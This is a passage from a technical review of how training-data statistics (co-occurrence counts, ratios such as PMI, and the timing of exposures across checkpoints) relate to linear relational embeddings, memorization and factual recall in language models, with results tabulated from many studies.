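At any one checkpoint, the whole-corpus count is too high by nearly the same factor for every common pair, so the correlation hardly changes. The count is misleading when a study combines checkpoints, because each relation would have the same count at all eight, although the model had read about 50 times as much about it by the last as by the first. Rare pairs have a second problem, because the share of their few co-occurrences that comes early varies by chance. If two pairs have 21 co-occurrences each, the model may have read three of one and none of the other by the first checkpoint.

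For common words, counting a small share of the data is enough. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, counted words in the data that Pythia had been trained on by each of its 154 checkpoints. They compared the counts with people's ratings of how novel a word's metaphorical use was. The correlation hardly changed from step 8 onward, after about 17 million tokens.

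### The evidence that only the total matters

Merullo and colleagues fitted LREs at each of the eight checkpoints. Relations whose average co-occurrence count was above the threshold had high causality scores at every checkpoint, including the first. They conclude that a good LRE forms once a relation has appeared often enough, regardless of when in training that happens.

This shows that a model doesn't need to reach a certain point in training before it can form a good LRE. In a shuffled corpus, examples of every common relation keep appearing until training ends, so the result doesn't show that an LRE would persist if the relation stopped appearing.

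The threshold is also one-sided, because some relations below it have good LREs too. Merullo and colleagues apparently calculated it over all checkpoints together. If early checkpoints needed 500 co-occurrences and late ones needed 2,000, a single threshold of 2,000 would still hold at every checkpoint. Fitting a separate threshold for each checkpoint would be a stricter test of whether the required count changes during training.

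Biderman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about memorized passages. They counted the sequences in each training batch that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized. If order made no difference, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. The counts fit this distribution extremely well, and the memorized sequences did not cluster near the beginning or end of training.

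### How the role of frequency changes early in training

Even if only the total matters for LREs, a count can predict a model's behavior well at one checkpoint and poorly at another. Momen and Zarrieß measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in context. A word with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3.0 (using natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 0.1% has 6.9.

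They computed the surprisal of 15,155 words at every checkpoint of Pythia-70M, the smallest model they studied, and correlated it with how rare each word was. The correlation was weak at first, rose sharply after 64 steps and peaked at step 128, when the model had read 268 million tokens. At the peak, it was 0.95 with word counts from the data the model had read so far and 0.89 with general English word frequencies from several sources. It then fell gradually to about 0.60. The choice of checkpoint therefore affected the correlation much more than the choice of corpus.

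A likely explanation is that a model first learns how common each word is and only later learns to use the context. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found this order in 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, predictions correlated most strongly with the frequency of single words, then with the statistics of two-word phrases, and so on up to five words. The order was the same for two training corpora and three architectures, and runs with different random seeds were almost identical. Seeds usually determine the order of the data as well as a model's starting weights, so these broad phases probably don't depend on which documents come first.

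Michaelov and colleagues used counts from the whole corpus at every checkpoint. A five-word phrase that occurs 20 times in the corpus has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 1% of the data. Part of the delay for longer phrases may therefore occur because the model has not read them yet, and cumulative counts could show how much.

None of this contradicts the finding about LREs, because the first OLMo checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues tested had been trained on about 150 times as many tokens as Pythia-70M had at its peak. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* describes a similarly short early phase in which a model simply names the more frequent of two countries.

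### Facts that a model learns and forgets

Results for single facts are less stable than averages. Gottesman and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. For each interval, they looked at the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in the training data during that interval. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of the interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse happened.

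The model learned more of the frequent facts, but also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, and learned 8% of the facts with only 1 to 10. It learned the most in the last 20,000 steps, although the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was lowest by then. The best interval also varied by relation. It was steps 80,000 to 100,000 for facts about which country something belongs to, and steps 60,000 to 80,000 for facts about religion.

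A model can forget only facts it has already learned, and it had learned far more of the frequent ones, so the 5.2% doesn't mean that frequent facts are more fragile. Some of the changes may also be small shifts between two answers to which the model gives about the same probability. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often answers switched between right and wrong over six later checkpoints of a longer run. The more an answer had switched, the easier it was to overturn by putting a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt. Switching therefore seems to be a sign that the model has learned a fact only weakly.

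*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found similar cycles when continuing the pretraining of existing models. Recall of facts about common entities improved briefly over the first passes and then got worse, while recall of rare ones hardly improved. In one run of 100 passes over the same documents, recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, even though the model kept getting better at predicting the documents. Ordinary pretraining repeats its data far less, so it probably causes less forgetting.

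A wrong answer also doesn't prove the fact is gone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* trained models on new facts one after another. When a model could no longer answer questions about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, the statement still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers named the newest fact instead.

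### The same text early or late

The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from experiments that change when a text appears in training but not how many times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. One model received all the copies in the first quarter of training, another in the last quarter, and a third throughout. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than the one that received them throughout.

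*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* shows how easily a study can miss such an effect. It repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted documents at known steps. In the finished model, a document from early in this stage had left about as strong a trace as one from late in it. The checkpoints show that two effects had almost canceled out:

| When the model read the document | Gain in log-likelihood per token at its peak | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
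|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate falls steadily to zero in this stage, so early documents change the weights more than late ones do. But more training follows the early documents and overwrites much of that change. The two effects cancel under this schedule, but wouldn't under a different one.

Something similar may explain why the Poisson test found no effect of order in Pythia, since it looked at which sequences the finished model had memorized. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* followed the same family of models through training and did find an effect, using a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose a model's average log-likelihood on a batch rises from −2.50 before it reads the batch to −2.38 at a later checkpoint, while its log-likelihood on text it never reads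 rises from −2.50 to −2.45. The batch gained 0.12 and the unread text gained 0.05, so memorization of the batch accounts for the remaining 0.07. The paper found that this quantity depends on the batch's place in the order and on the learning rate. Memorization was stronger for the last batches, and larger models kept more of what they had memorized.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) also suggests that the rate of memorization isn't constant. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the number of memorized sequences grew more slowly than the amount of data read. The share of those sequences that were heavily duplicated fell over most of training, so repeated exposure alone can't explain the growth.

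When the model read a passage may matter more for duplicated passages than for rare ones. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) simulated a training update at each Pythia checkpoint and split its effect on a passage into the part due to that passage and the part due to other data. For memorized passages with more than five copies, the other data pushed the model away from the memorized wording from step 256 onward, so the model needed further copies to keep it. For memorized passages with up to five copies, the other data made little difference on average. The experiment used only 32 passages of each kind and tested exact wording rather than facts.

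*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts at different points in the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. When the facts appeared in varied wordings, the model's memory of the original wording faded at a rate of 0.26 if they were inserted after about 500 billion tokens of training, and 0.22 if after 1.5 trillion. For questions that required combining facts, the rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15. An earlier checkpoint, at about 170 billion tokens, was too unstable to give a rate. A co-occurrence late in training may therefore have a more lasting effect than one in the middle.

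### Whether activations reflect recency

Timing can also affect a model's hidden states. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each person's name with a random string so that the model couldn't use what it had learned in pretraining. They averaged the model's hidden states for the people in each set and projected the six averages onto a plane, where they lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training.

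A linear classifier distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it hadn't trained on. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, that set's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average toward that end, so a set's position depends on how much the model trained on it as well as how recently. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

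Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test whether the effect occurs in pretraining, which doesn't present people in separate blocks. If the effect does occur there, it would matter mainly for rare names, because a shuffled corpus repeats common ones often. A researcher who already has cumulative counts can record the number of steps since a name last appeared and check whether that number explains anything the count doesn't.

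### How a stable threshold can coexist with unstable facts

A relation's causality score is an average over many subjects, so it can stay steady while the results for individual subjects change. The same is true of accuracy. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions about capitals correctly at one checkpoint, then forgets six and learns seven, its accuracy is now 91%, although 13 answers have changed.

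The LRE also doesn't depend on the model recalling any particular fact. Merullo and colleagues fitted each LRE on the same eight examples at every checkpoint, whether or not the model answered them correctly, and this worked as well as using only correct answers. Causality can even be higher than the model's accuracy. For the relation between a food and its country, causality was 65% at a point when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Such gaps closed as training continued.

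Shuffling also helps, because the model sees a common fact again before its trace has faded. In 2 trillion tokens, a pair with 1,000 co-occurrences comes up every 2 billion tokens on average. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a document's trace had 68% of its peak strength after 2 to 4 billion tokens, but 19% after 25 to 34 billion. A star and its constellation, with about 21 co-occurrences, come up only once every 95 billion tokens. If facts fade at anything like the rate of these documents, the model loses most of the trace of one such exposure before the next. The comparison is rough, because the documents came at the end of another model's training.

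The final count is therefore probably a good enough summary of the model's exposure to a relation well above the threshold. Researchers also need to know when the exposures came if they are studying a rare fact or any checkpoint before the last.

### What a test with reshuffled data would show

None of these studies varied the order of the data and then measured LREs. The simplest test would be to reshuffle the data at random and retrain. Common relations would still appear at a steady rate, so their causality scores should hardly change. If the scores of rare relations differed between runs with the same counts, the differences would come from timing and chance, and their size would show how reliable the score is for those relations.

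Ai2 has released some of the necessary models, which were trained through OLMo 2 1B's final stage with three random seeds that change the order of the data. On documents that neither of two such runs had read, their log-likelihoods differed by 0.0001 per token on average, whereas reading a document once raised log-likelihood by 0.022 per token. But these runs share 4 trillion tokens of earlier training, so most LREs would have formed before the runs diverged.

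Concentrating a relation's exposures in one part of training would be a stronger test, and it could be run on models that Wei and colleagues have already trained. Four of these models read biographies of invented people, each in a different quarter of training. A researcher could fit an LRE from person to university in each model and compare groups of people whose biographies had the same number of copies. The four scores should agree if only the total matters, while the model that read the biographies last should score highest if recency matters. Names can hint at a person's nationality, and so perhaps at their university, but testing the models on people whose biographies were left out would show how much they can guess from a name alone.

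For larger models, *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using saved checkpoints instead of retraining. The method estimates how well the model would do on a batch if that batch had come at a chosen position in training, averaged over many random orders of the other batches. A relation with thousands of co-occurrences is spread over thousands of batches, so the method would have to move all those batches together.

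## Whether raw counts or ratios of counts track model internals

A researcher who has counted mentions of Georgia, of Tbilisi and of the two together can use the raw counts or divide one by another, for example to get the share of documents mentioning Georgia that also mention Tbilisi. Two studies have compared such numbers as predictors of how well an LRE works, and they reached different conclusions about which is best. The table shows each number's correlation with the LRE score across relations.

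| Number compared with the LRE score | OLMo 1B and 7B, causality | Olmo 3 7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object co-occurrence | 0.82 | 0.457 |
| Subject count | 0.66 | 0.138 |
| Object count | 0.59 | 0.571 |
| Share of the subject's documents that contain the object, averaged over pairs | not reported | 0.449 |
| The same share, pooled | not reported | 0.550 |
| Share of the object's documents that contain the subject, averaged over pairs | not reported | −0.415 |
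| The same share, pooled | not reported | −0.145 |

In Merullo and colleagues' results (middle column), co-occurrence was clearly the best predictor. In Rohweder and colleagues' results (right column), the object's count did better than co-occurrence, and the subject's count predicted almost nothing.

Pooling means adding up the counts for all of a relation's pairs before dividing. Suppose one country appears in 1,000,000 documents, 500,000 of which also name its capital, and another appears in 10 documents, one of which names its capital. The two shares are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The pooled share is 500,001 / 1,000,010, or about 0.50, because the first country supplies nearly all the documents.

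The negative correlations probably come from relations like a person's mother. Many of these mothers' names rarely appear without their famous child's name, so the share is high, but the LRE has a faithfulness of only 0.07. Documents that mention Asia hardly ever mention any particular Asian landmark, so that share is close to zero, yet the LRE for a landmark's continent has a faithfulness of 0.92. Rohweder and colleagues point out that dividing one share by the other leaves the object's count divided by the subject's. A conditional frequency can therefore partly measure how common the object is, not just how closely it is associated with the subject.

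They also call their frequency results exploratory. The relations share some subjects and objects, and the p-values aren't adjusted for the ten measures tested. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005. The object count (p = 0.001) and the pooled share (p = 0.002) would still be significant, but co-occurrence (p = 0.015) would not.

The ranking of the measures is even less certain. With 28 relations, correlations of 0.571 and 0.457 do not differ significantly on a standard test for comparing correlations, even if the two counts correlate with each other at 0.9. The gap between 0.82 and 0.66 is wider, but with 24 relations it is significant only if pair counts and subject counts correlate at more than about 0.8.

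### What could have reversed the order

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could matter:

| | OLMo study | Olmo 3 study |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 24 factual relations | 28 relations whose subjects are named entities |
| LRE score | causality | faithfulness |
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman |
| Pair counted when both names are in | the same training sequence | the same document |
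| Point in training | eight checkpoints, with cumulative counts | finished model, with three training mixes combined |
| Names | literal terms | literal names, without aliases |
| Summary for each relation | mean over its pairs | mean over its pairs, with logged and pooled versions |

The LRE score is the most likely cause. An LRE can be faithful without using much information about the subject if there are only a few possible answers, and such answers tend to be common words. In the landmark-to-continent relation, each continent is the answer for 189 landmarks on average. Merullo and colleagues dropped this relation because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. Rohweder and colleagues kept it, along with relations from a name to a religion and from a name to a birthplace, both with a faithfulness of 0.97. Relations like these would make the object's count a good predictor of faithfulness.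 They would do less to make it a good predictor of causality, because an edit succeeds only if it produces another subject's answer.

Rohweder and colleagues found some support for this. The average number of subjects per answer correlated with faithfulness at 0.355 (p = 0.064). A general tendency to output common tokens doesn't explain the result, because the average probability of each answer's first token after ten short generic prefixes did not predict faithfulness (−0.111). They didn't control the frequency correlations for the number of possible answers, which would be simple to do with their released data.

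Individual errors suggest that an LRE can return a common object instead of the correct one. Rohweder and colleagues tested an LRE for capitals on 22 countries whose capitals the model itself gave correctly. The LRE gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text. Its mistakes included Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland.

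Literal matching undercounts pairs more than single names, because it misses a pair if either name appears in another form. If a search finds half the mentions of a subject and 80% of the mentions of an object, and the misses are independent, it finds 40% of the pairs. When these losses vary between relations, they add noise to the pair count and weaken its correlation, as the attenuation formula in the first section shows. Both studies have this problem, though, so it explains the reversal only if names varied more in the Olmo 3 study.

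The type of correlation also matters. In the Olmo 3 study, 11 of the 28 relations have a faithfulness between 0.86 and 1.00. Spearman's method spreads these over 11 ranks, although the differences between them are small and some relations have fewer than ten test items. The capitals relation ranks tenth with a score of 0.875. If that score came from eight subjects, one more match would tie it with the top relation, and one fewer would drop it to thirteenth.

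If the OLMo study pooled its checkpoints, this probably raised all the correlations, because every relation's counts grow about 50-fold between the first checkpoint and the last while its LRE tends to improve. Subject, object and pair counts all share this upward trend, so pooling alone is unlikely to make pair counts correlate more strongly than the other two.

Two of the differences matter less. Document and sequence counts agree closely for pairs, as an earlier section showed, although this is little evidence about single names. Taking logarithms before averaging, rather than after, can change the order of relations. If four pairs co-occur 10, 10, 10 and 1,000,000 times, the mean is about 250,000, but the mean of the base-10 logarithms is 2.25. A relation whose four pairs each co-occur 1,000 times has a lower mean but a higher mean logarithm, 3. In the Olmo 3 study, averaging the logarithms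 changed the correlation for co-occurrence only from 0.457 to 0.419, still below the correlation for the object count.

The score, the relations, the model and the type of correlation all changed at once, so we can't tell from the published results which of them reversed the order. The model alone could matter a great deal. Rohweder and colleagues also used another predictor of faithfulness, the entity lens, which uses the prompt "[subject] is known for" to estimate what a model associates with a subject. It correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in Olmo 3 but only 0.43 in GPT-J. The most useful next step would be to measure causality on Olmo 3 for the same 28 relations and compare it with the existing counts.

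### An error on the model's side

The entity lens predicted faithfulness better than any of the frequency measures, though it uses no counts and no information about the relation. Its correlation was 0.74, but it would have been 0.42 without the correction to two relations about years that had falsely scored 1.000, as the first section explained.

Two relations out of 28 can distort the correlation this much because Spearman's formula squares the differences between ranks. After the correction, the relation between presidents and their birth years ranks 14th for faithfulness and 26th for the lens score, a difference of 12. With a false faithfulness of 1.000, it would share the top rank, and the difference would grow to about 24. The squared difference would rise from 144 to about 576. The false scores would also have distorted the frequency correlations, which all use the same measure of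 faithfulness. A researcher who finds a weak correlation should therefore check how the model was scored before attributing the result to the counts.

### What a ratio measures

Two common names will often share a document by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two terms appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(*s*, *o*) = log [ P(*s*, *o*) / (P(*s*) P(*o*)) ]

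The following counts are invented, for a corpus of one million documents:

| Pair | Subject | Object | Both | Both, expected by chance | PMI (base 2) | Share of subject's documents with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 100,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| Georgia, Tbilisi | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.08 |
| A star, its constellation | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.0004 | 14.6 | 0.50 |

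France and Paris rank first by raw count and last by PMI. The star ranks first and Georgia last by conditional share.

PMI is known to overstate the association between rare terms. If two unrelated names each appear in 20 documents and happen to appear together in one, their PMI is 11.3, much higher than that of Georgia and Tbilisi. PMI also subtracts the logarithm of the object's overall frequency from the logarithm of the conditional share. In the Olmo 3 study, more common objects were associated with better LREs, so this subtraction would probably make the prediction worse, but neither LRE study reports a correlation with PMI.

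### Ratios and counts in word vectors

The best reason to take ratios seriously comes from older models that assign each word one fixed vector. These vectors often support arithmetic. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". When this works, the difference between the vectors of the two words in a pair is roughly the same for every pair in a relation, which is a simpler linear structure than an LRE.

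Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when this happens. They studied skip-gram with negative sampling, a method that trains word vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that it implicitly encodes a table of the PMI between words. They proved that, under idealized conditions, the differences are the same only if a quantity they call csPMI is equal for every pair in the relation:

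csPMI(*x*, *y*) = PMI(*x*, *y*) + log P(*x*, *y*) = log [ P(*x* | *y*) P(*y* | *x*) ]

csPMI is the logarithm of the product of the two conditional shares in the first table. How much it varies within a relation matters, but its average doesn't have to be high.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on vectors trained on Wikipedia, using 14 sets of analogies. The more csPMI varied within a set, the less often vector arithmetic gave the right answer (*r* = −0.70). How often the paired words co-occurred also mattered. Accuracy was 95.4% for countries and well-known capitals, which had a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences per pair, but only 9.2% for countries and currencies, which had a median of 19.

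Their published figures for the 14 sets give a Spearman correlation with accuracy of 0.71 for median pair frequency and −0.71 for the variance of csPMI. Each partial correlation, controlling for the other variable, has an absolute value of 0.64. The two explanations can give opposite predictions about which of two sets should have higher accuracy. Cities and their states have the highest median pair frequency (4,483), but their csPMI varies widely and accuracy is 74.4%. Singular and plural nouns have a median of only 342.5, but their csPMI varies little and accuracy is 87.7%.

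Plausibly, ratios determine the structure a model should learn, and raw counts determine how precisely it can learn that structure. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the vectors matched the PMI table more closely for frequent pairs. Ratios estimated from few examples are also unreliable. If co-occurrences are independent, a count of 19 has a typical error of about 23%, compared with 1.7% for a count of 3,436.

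Nobody seems to have tested how the variance of csPMI across a relation's pairs relates to LREs. Both LRE studies averaged over each relation's pairs, which hides how much the pairs differ. The test needs only the counts of each subject, object and pair, which Rohweder and colleagues have already collected, but the many pairs that rarely or never co-occur would need careful treatment.

### Why modern models might follow ratios

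Language models give a word different hidden states in different contexts, so results about fixed vectors may not carry over. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues studied a simplified model of next-token prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). In this model, each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female, and the context determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female.

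They proved that a concept gets a consistent direction if the learned odds between its paired words match the concept's overall odds whenever the context leaves the concept open. Suppose male words are three times as common as female ones overall. When the context leaves the sex open, "king" must then be three times as probable as "queen", and "man" three times as probable as "woman". If so, the direction from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman", apart from a part of the space that the proof sets aside. Whether royalty comes up in a tenth of the text or a thousandth doesn't matter, because the condition depends only on the odds.

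Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this matching condition is strict. It holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but real text might mention five kings for every queen and only three men for every woman. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave a second explanation that doesn't need matched odds. In a simplified part of the training problem, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, gradually lines up the directions for the same concept. In their simulations, linear directions emerged even when the dependencies between concepts were randomly generated.

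Raw counts could still matter under the second result, since the directions line up fully only in the limit of endless training. A model that has seen a relation more often may be closer to that limit, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. Their theory explains why linear structure tends to appear, but not why capitals have a good LRE and chief executives a poor one. Merullo and colleagues propose that frequency explains this difference.

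More recent work predicts the shape of representations directly from a ratio. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a normalized version of the co-occurrence table:

*M* = (P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) P(*j*)) / ½(P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*) P(*j*))

For pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, *M* is close to PMI with natural logarithms. But *M* cannot exceed 2, which reduces the problem with rare pairs. In the invented example, *M* is 1.33 for France and Paris, 1.95 for Georgia and Tbilisi, and 2.00 for the star and its constellation.

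Karkada and colleagues found that how strongly two months are associated in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word vectors trained on associations with this pattern should arrange the months in a circle. Vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model both showed this circle. They used the same reasoning to predict that historical years lie along an open curve and that a map of the American states can be recovered from the vectors for their names.

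The circle also remained when they blanked out every table entry that paired one month with another. They left May out of this analysis and used vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Words such as "ski" occur more with December than with August, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. Number words, which have no season, didn't help. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that word analogies are robust in the same way, and that they are stronger when the table contains the logarithm of the ratio.

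This challenges any study that counts only pairs, whether it uses totals or ratios. What a model learns about Georgia and Tbilisi may depend partly on how both relate to "Caucasus", "lari" and thousands of other words. But months and years are points on a scale, while an LRE maps a subject to a different kind of thing, such as a person to an employer. Karkada and colleagues' proofs also cover only word vectors, and their evidence for language models is a close match between prediction and measurement.

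### Phrase frequency against predictability

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) include both a raw count and a ratio in one analysis of a language model's hidden states. Their paper, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, tests whether models treat phrases like "pick up" as single units. They trained a classifier to recognize the hidden state of "up" when it is an ordinary preposition, then applied it to "up" after thousands of verbs. They interpret a low score as a sign that the model stores the phrase as a whole, because "up" no longer looks like the ordinary preposition.

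A single regression predicts the classifier's score from two numbers for each phrase. Frequency is the logarithm of how often the phrase occurs. Predictability is the logarithm of the odds that "up" follows the verb. If a verb occurs 1,000 times and "up" follows it 600 times, the odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Because the regression includes both numbers, each effect is what remains after accounting for the other. The table shows how much the score changes when each number rises by one standard deviation.

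| Model | Frequency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| 350 million parameters | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | −0.74 | −0.14 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −1.00 | −2.72 |

The raw count and the ratio both matter in all four models. In the three small models, which Houghton and colleagues trained on 150 million tokens, the raw count has the larger effect. In Olmo 3, the ratio's effect is 2.7 times as large as the count's. Olmo 3 is bigger and was also trained on far more varied data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size or data variety makes the ratio more important.

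The effect of frequency was also more reliable than that of predictability. In a second experiment, where the classifier also learned to recognize "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy", frequency again lowered the score in every model. Predictability lowered it in Olmo 3 and the 350-million-parameter model, had no effect in the smallest model, and raised it in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

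The counts for Olmo 3 came from an older version of Dolma because infini-gram had no index of the newer corpus. Houghton and colleagues expect the relative frequencies of phrases like these to be about the same in both. The finding concerns a single construction and may not hold for facts.

### Page views, single counts and pair counts

Wikipedia page views, the older measure of how well known an entity is, reflect what people read about, which can differ from what they write about. For example, a minor historical figure's page may get many visits after a film comes out, long after a model's training data was collected.

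Gottesman and colleagues compared five predictors of whether their 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model answers a question correctly: the page views of the subject, the page views of the answer, the number of training chunks that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both. The number that mention both tracked accuracy best, including for models trained on more than Wikipedia. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues on the value of counting pairs, although the evidence is about correct answers, not LREs.

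The comparison didn't include any ratios. Another experiment by Gottesman and colleagues comes closer because it compares two pair counts. It used the previous section's test of whether a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", overturns the model's answer. If the model's choice between the two cities depended on how often each appears with France, a false answer that often appears with the subject should be more likely to overturn the model's answer.

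As expected, the false answer won most often when the true answer rarely appeared with the subject. But, contrary to expectation, it also won more often when the false answer itself rarely appeared with the subject. A simple ratio of the two counts can't explain both effects. A model trained on many texts that mention France and Rome together may also have learned how the two are related, which would make it less likely to adopt the false answer.

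### Predicting counts from a model

If frequency shapes LREs, we should be able to estimate from a model how often something appeared in its training data, which would be useful when developers keep the corpus secret. Merullo and colleagues tried this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were measurements of how well an LRE works for a fact, including faithfulness and causality, along with the model's accuracy and the probability it gives the right answer. They tested the forest on relations it had not been trained on.

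For objects such as "The Beatles", the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. The average error on a natural log scale was 2.1 (a factor of about 8), compared with 4.2 (a factor of about 67) without the LRE measurements. The most informative measurement was a strict form of causality, which counts an edit as successful only if the intended answer becomes the model's top prediction.

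The method also transferred between models. Merullo and colleagues trained the forest on one model and tested it on the other, after adjusting for the size of the two corpora. The table shows how often the prediction was within a factor of ten:

| Features used | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Pair count, GPT-J | Pair count, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE measurements | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
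| Probability and accuracy only | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

Pair counts seem easier to predict because most pairs have similar counts, so guessing the average does nearly as well as the forest. The LRE measurements help most with object counts on GPT-J, where they double the success rate of guessing the average. This is surprising, because pair counts had the highest correlation with causality. But that correlation compares averages for whole relations, while the forest predicts the count of one item at a time. Among individual facts, LRE quality may track how common the answer is more closely than how often the pair occurs, which would fit the object count's lead in the Olmo 3 study.

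Individual predictions can be far off. The forest estimated 2,986,989 occurrences of "Australia", which was fairly close to the true count of 3,582,602, but it estimated 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which occurs only 2,817 times. Estimates for the same object can also differ greatly depending on the subject. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 5,826 when the fact was about Prince William and 131 when it was about Prince Harry.

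## What happens when the count itself is changed

Most of the evidence in earlier sections is correlational, so it can't show which count is the right one. Frequent entities differ from rare ones in other ways. France has more mentions than Timor-Leste, but it has also been written about for centuries longer, is described in more detail, and has kept one English name, while Timor-Leste was long known as East Timor. Any of these differences could help a model learn facts about France. The counts also rise and fall together, so natural text offers few cases in which one is high and another low.

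Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare facts simply because those questions are harder. Human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But the annotators had the relevant text in front of them, so the test measured how hard the questions are to answer from a page, not how hard the facts are to remember. A stronger test is to change how often a fact appears in the training data and see whether the model's accuracy changes.

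### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the result of such a change from existing models. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in a blank in a sentence, and counted sentences in the Wikipedia articles and books that the models had trained on. "Safari" shared 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google". They estimated how much being the top name on such a list raises the chance that a model gives that name as its answer. Their calculation uses a standard formula from causal inference:

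P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*)

do(*X*) means that someone sets *X* instead of observing it, and *Z* stands for whatever influences both *X* and *Y*. The formula compares only cases with the same *Z* and then averages over all values of *Z*. Suppose a model gives the top name 70% of the time and the runner-up 40% among common pairs, and 20% and 10% among rare pairs. If half of all pairs are common, the effect is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 20 percentage points.

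The test included sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to", because a model that still answers "Apple" isn't using the rest of the sentence. For BERT-base, being the name that most often shares a sentence with the subject raised the chance of being the answer by 18.5 points. Being the name that most often appears with the wording, whatever the subject, raised it by 12.4 points, and appearing in that exact sentence raised it by 3.0. In a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained on the same text, the wording had a larger effect than the subject, at 16.6 points compared with 5.8.

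The estimate is causal only if *Z* includes every confounder, which nobody can check. The researchers' causal diagram omits an entity's age and how consistently people name it. They also reduce the count to a ranking, so the result doesn't show what effect a hundred more sentences about Safari and Apple would have.

### Removing documents and training again

Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document in C4 that their entity linker had matched to one of these questions, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the remaining documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few matching documents, but the second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many.

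This experiment set the number of documents containing both entities to zero and didn't test any value between zero and the original count. Deleting a document also removes any other information about either entity that it contained. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

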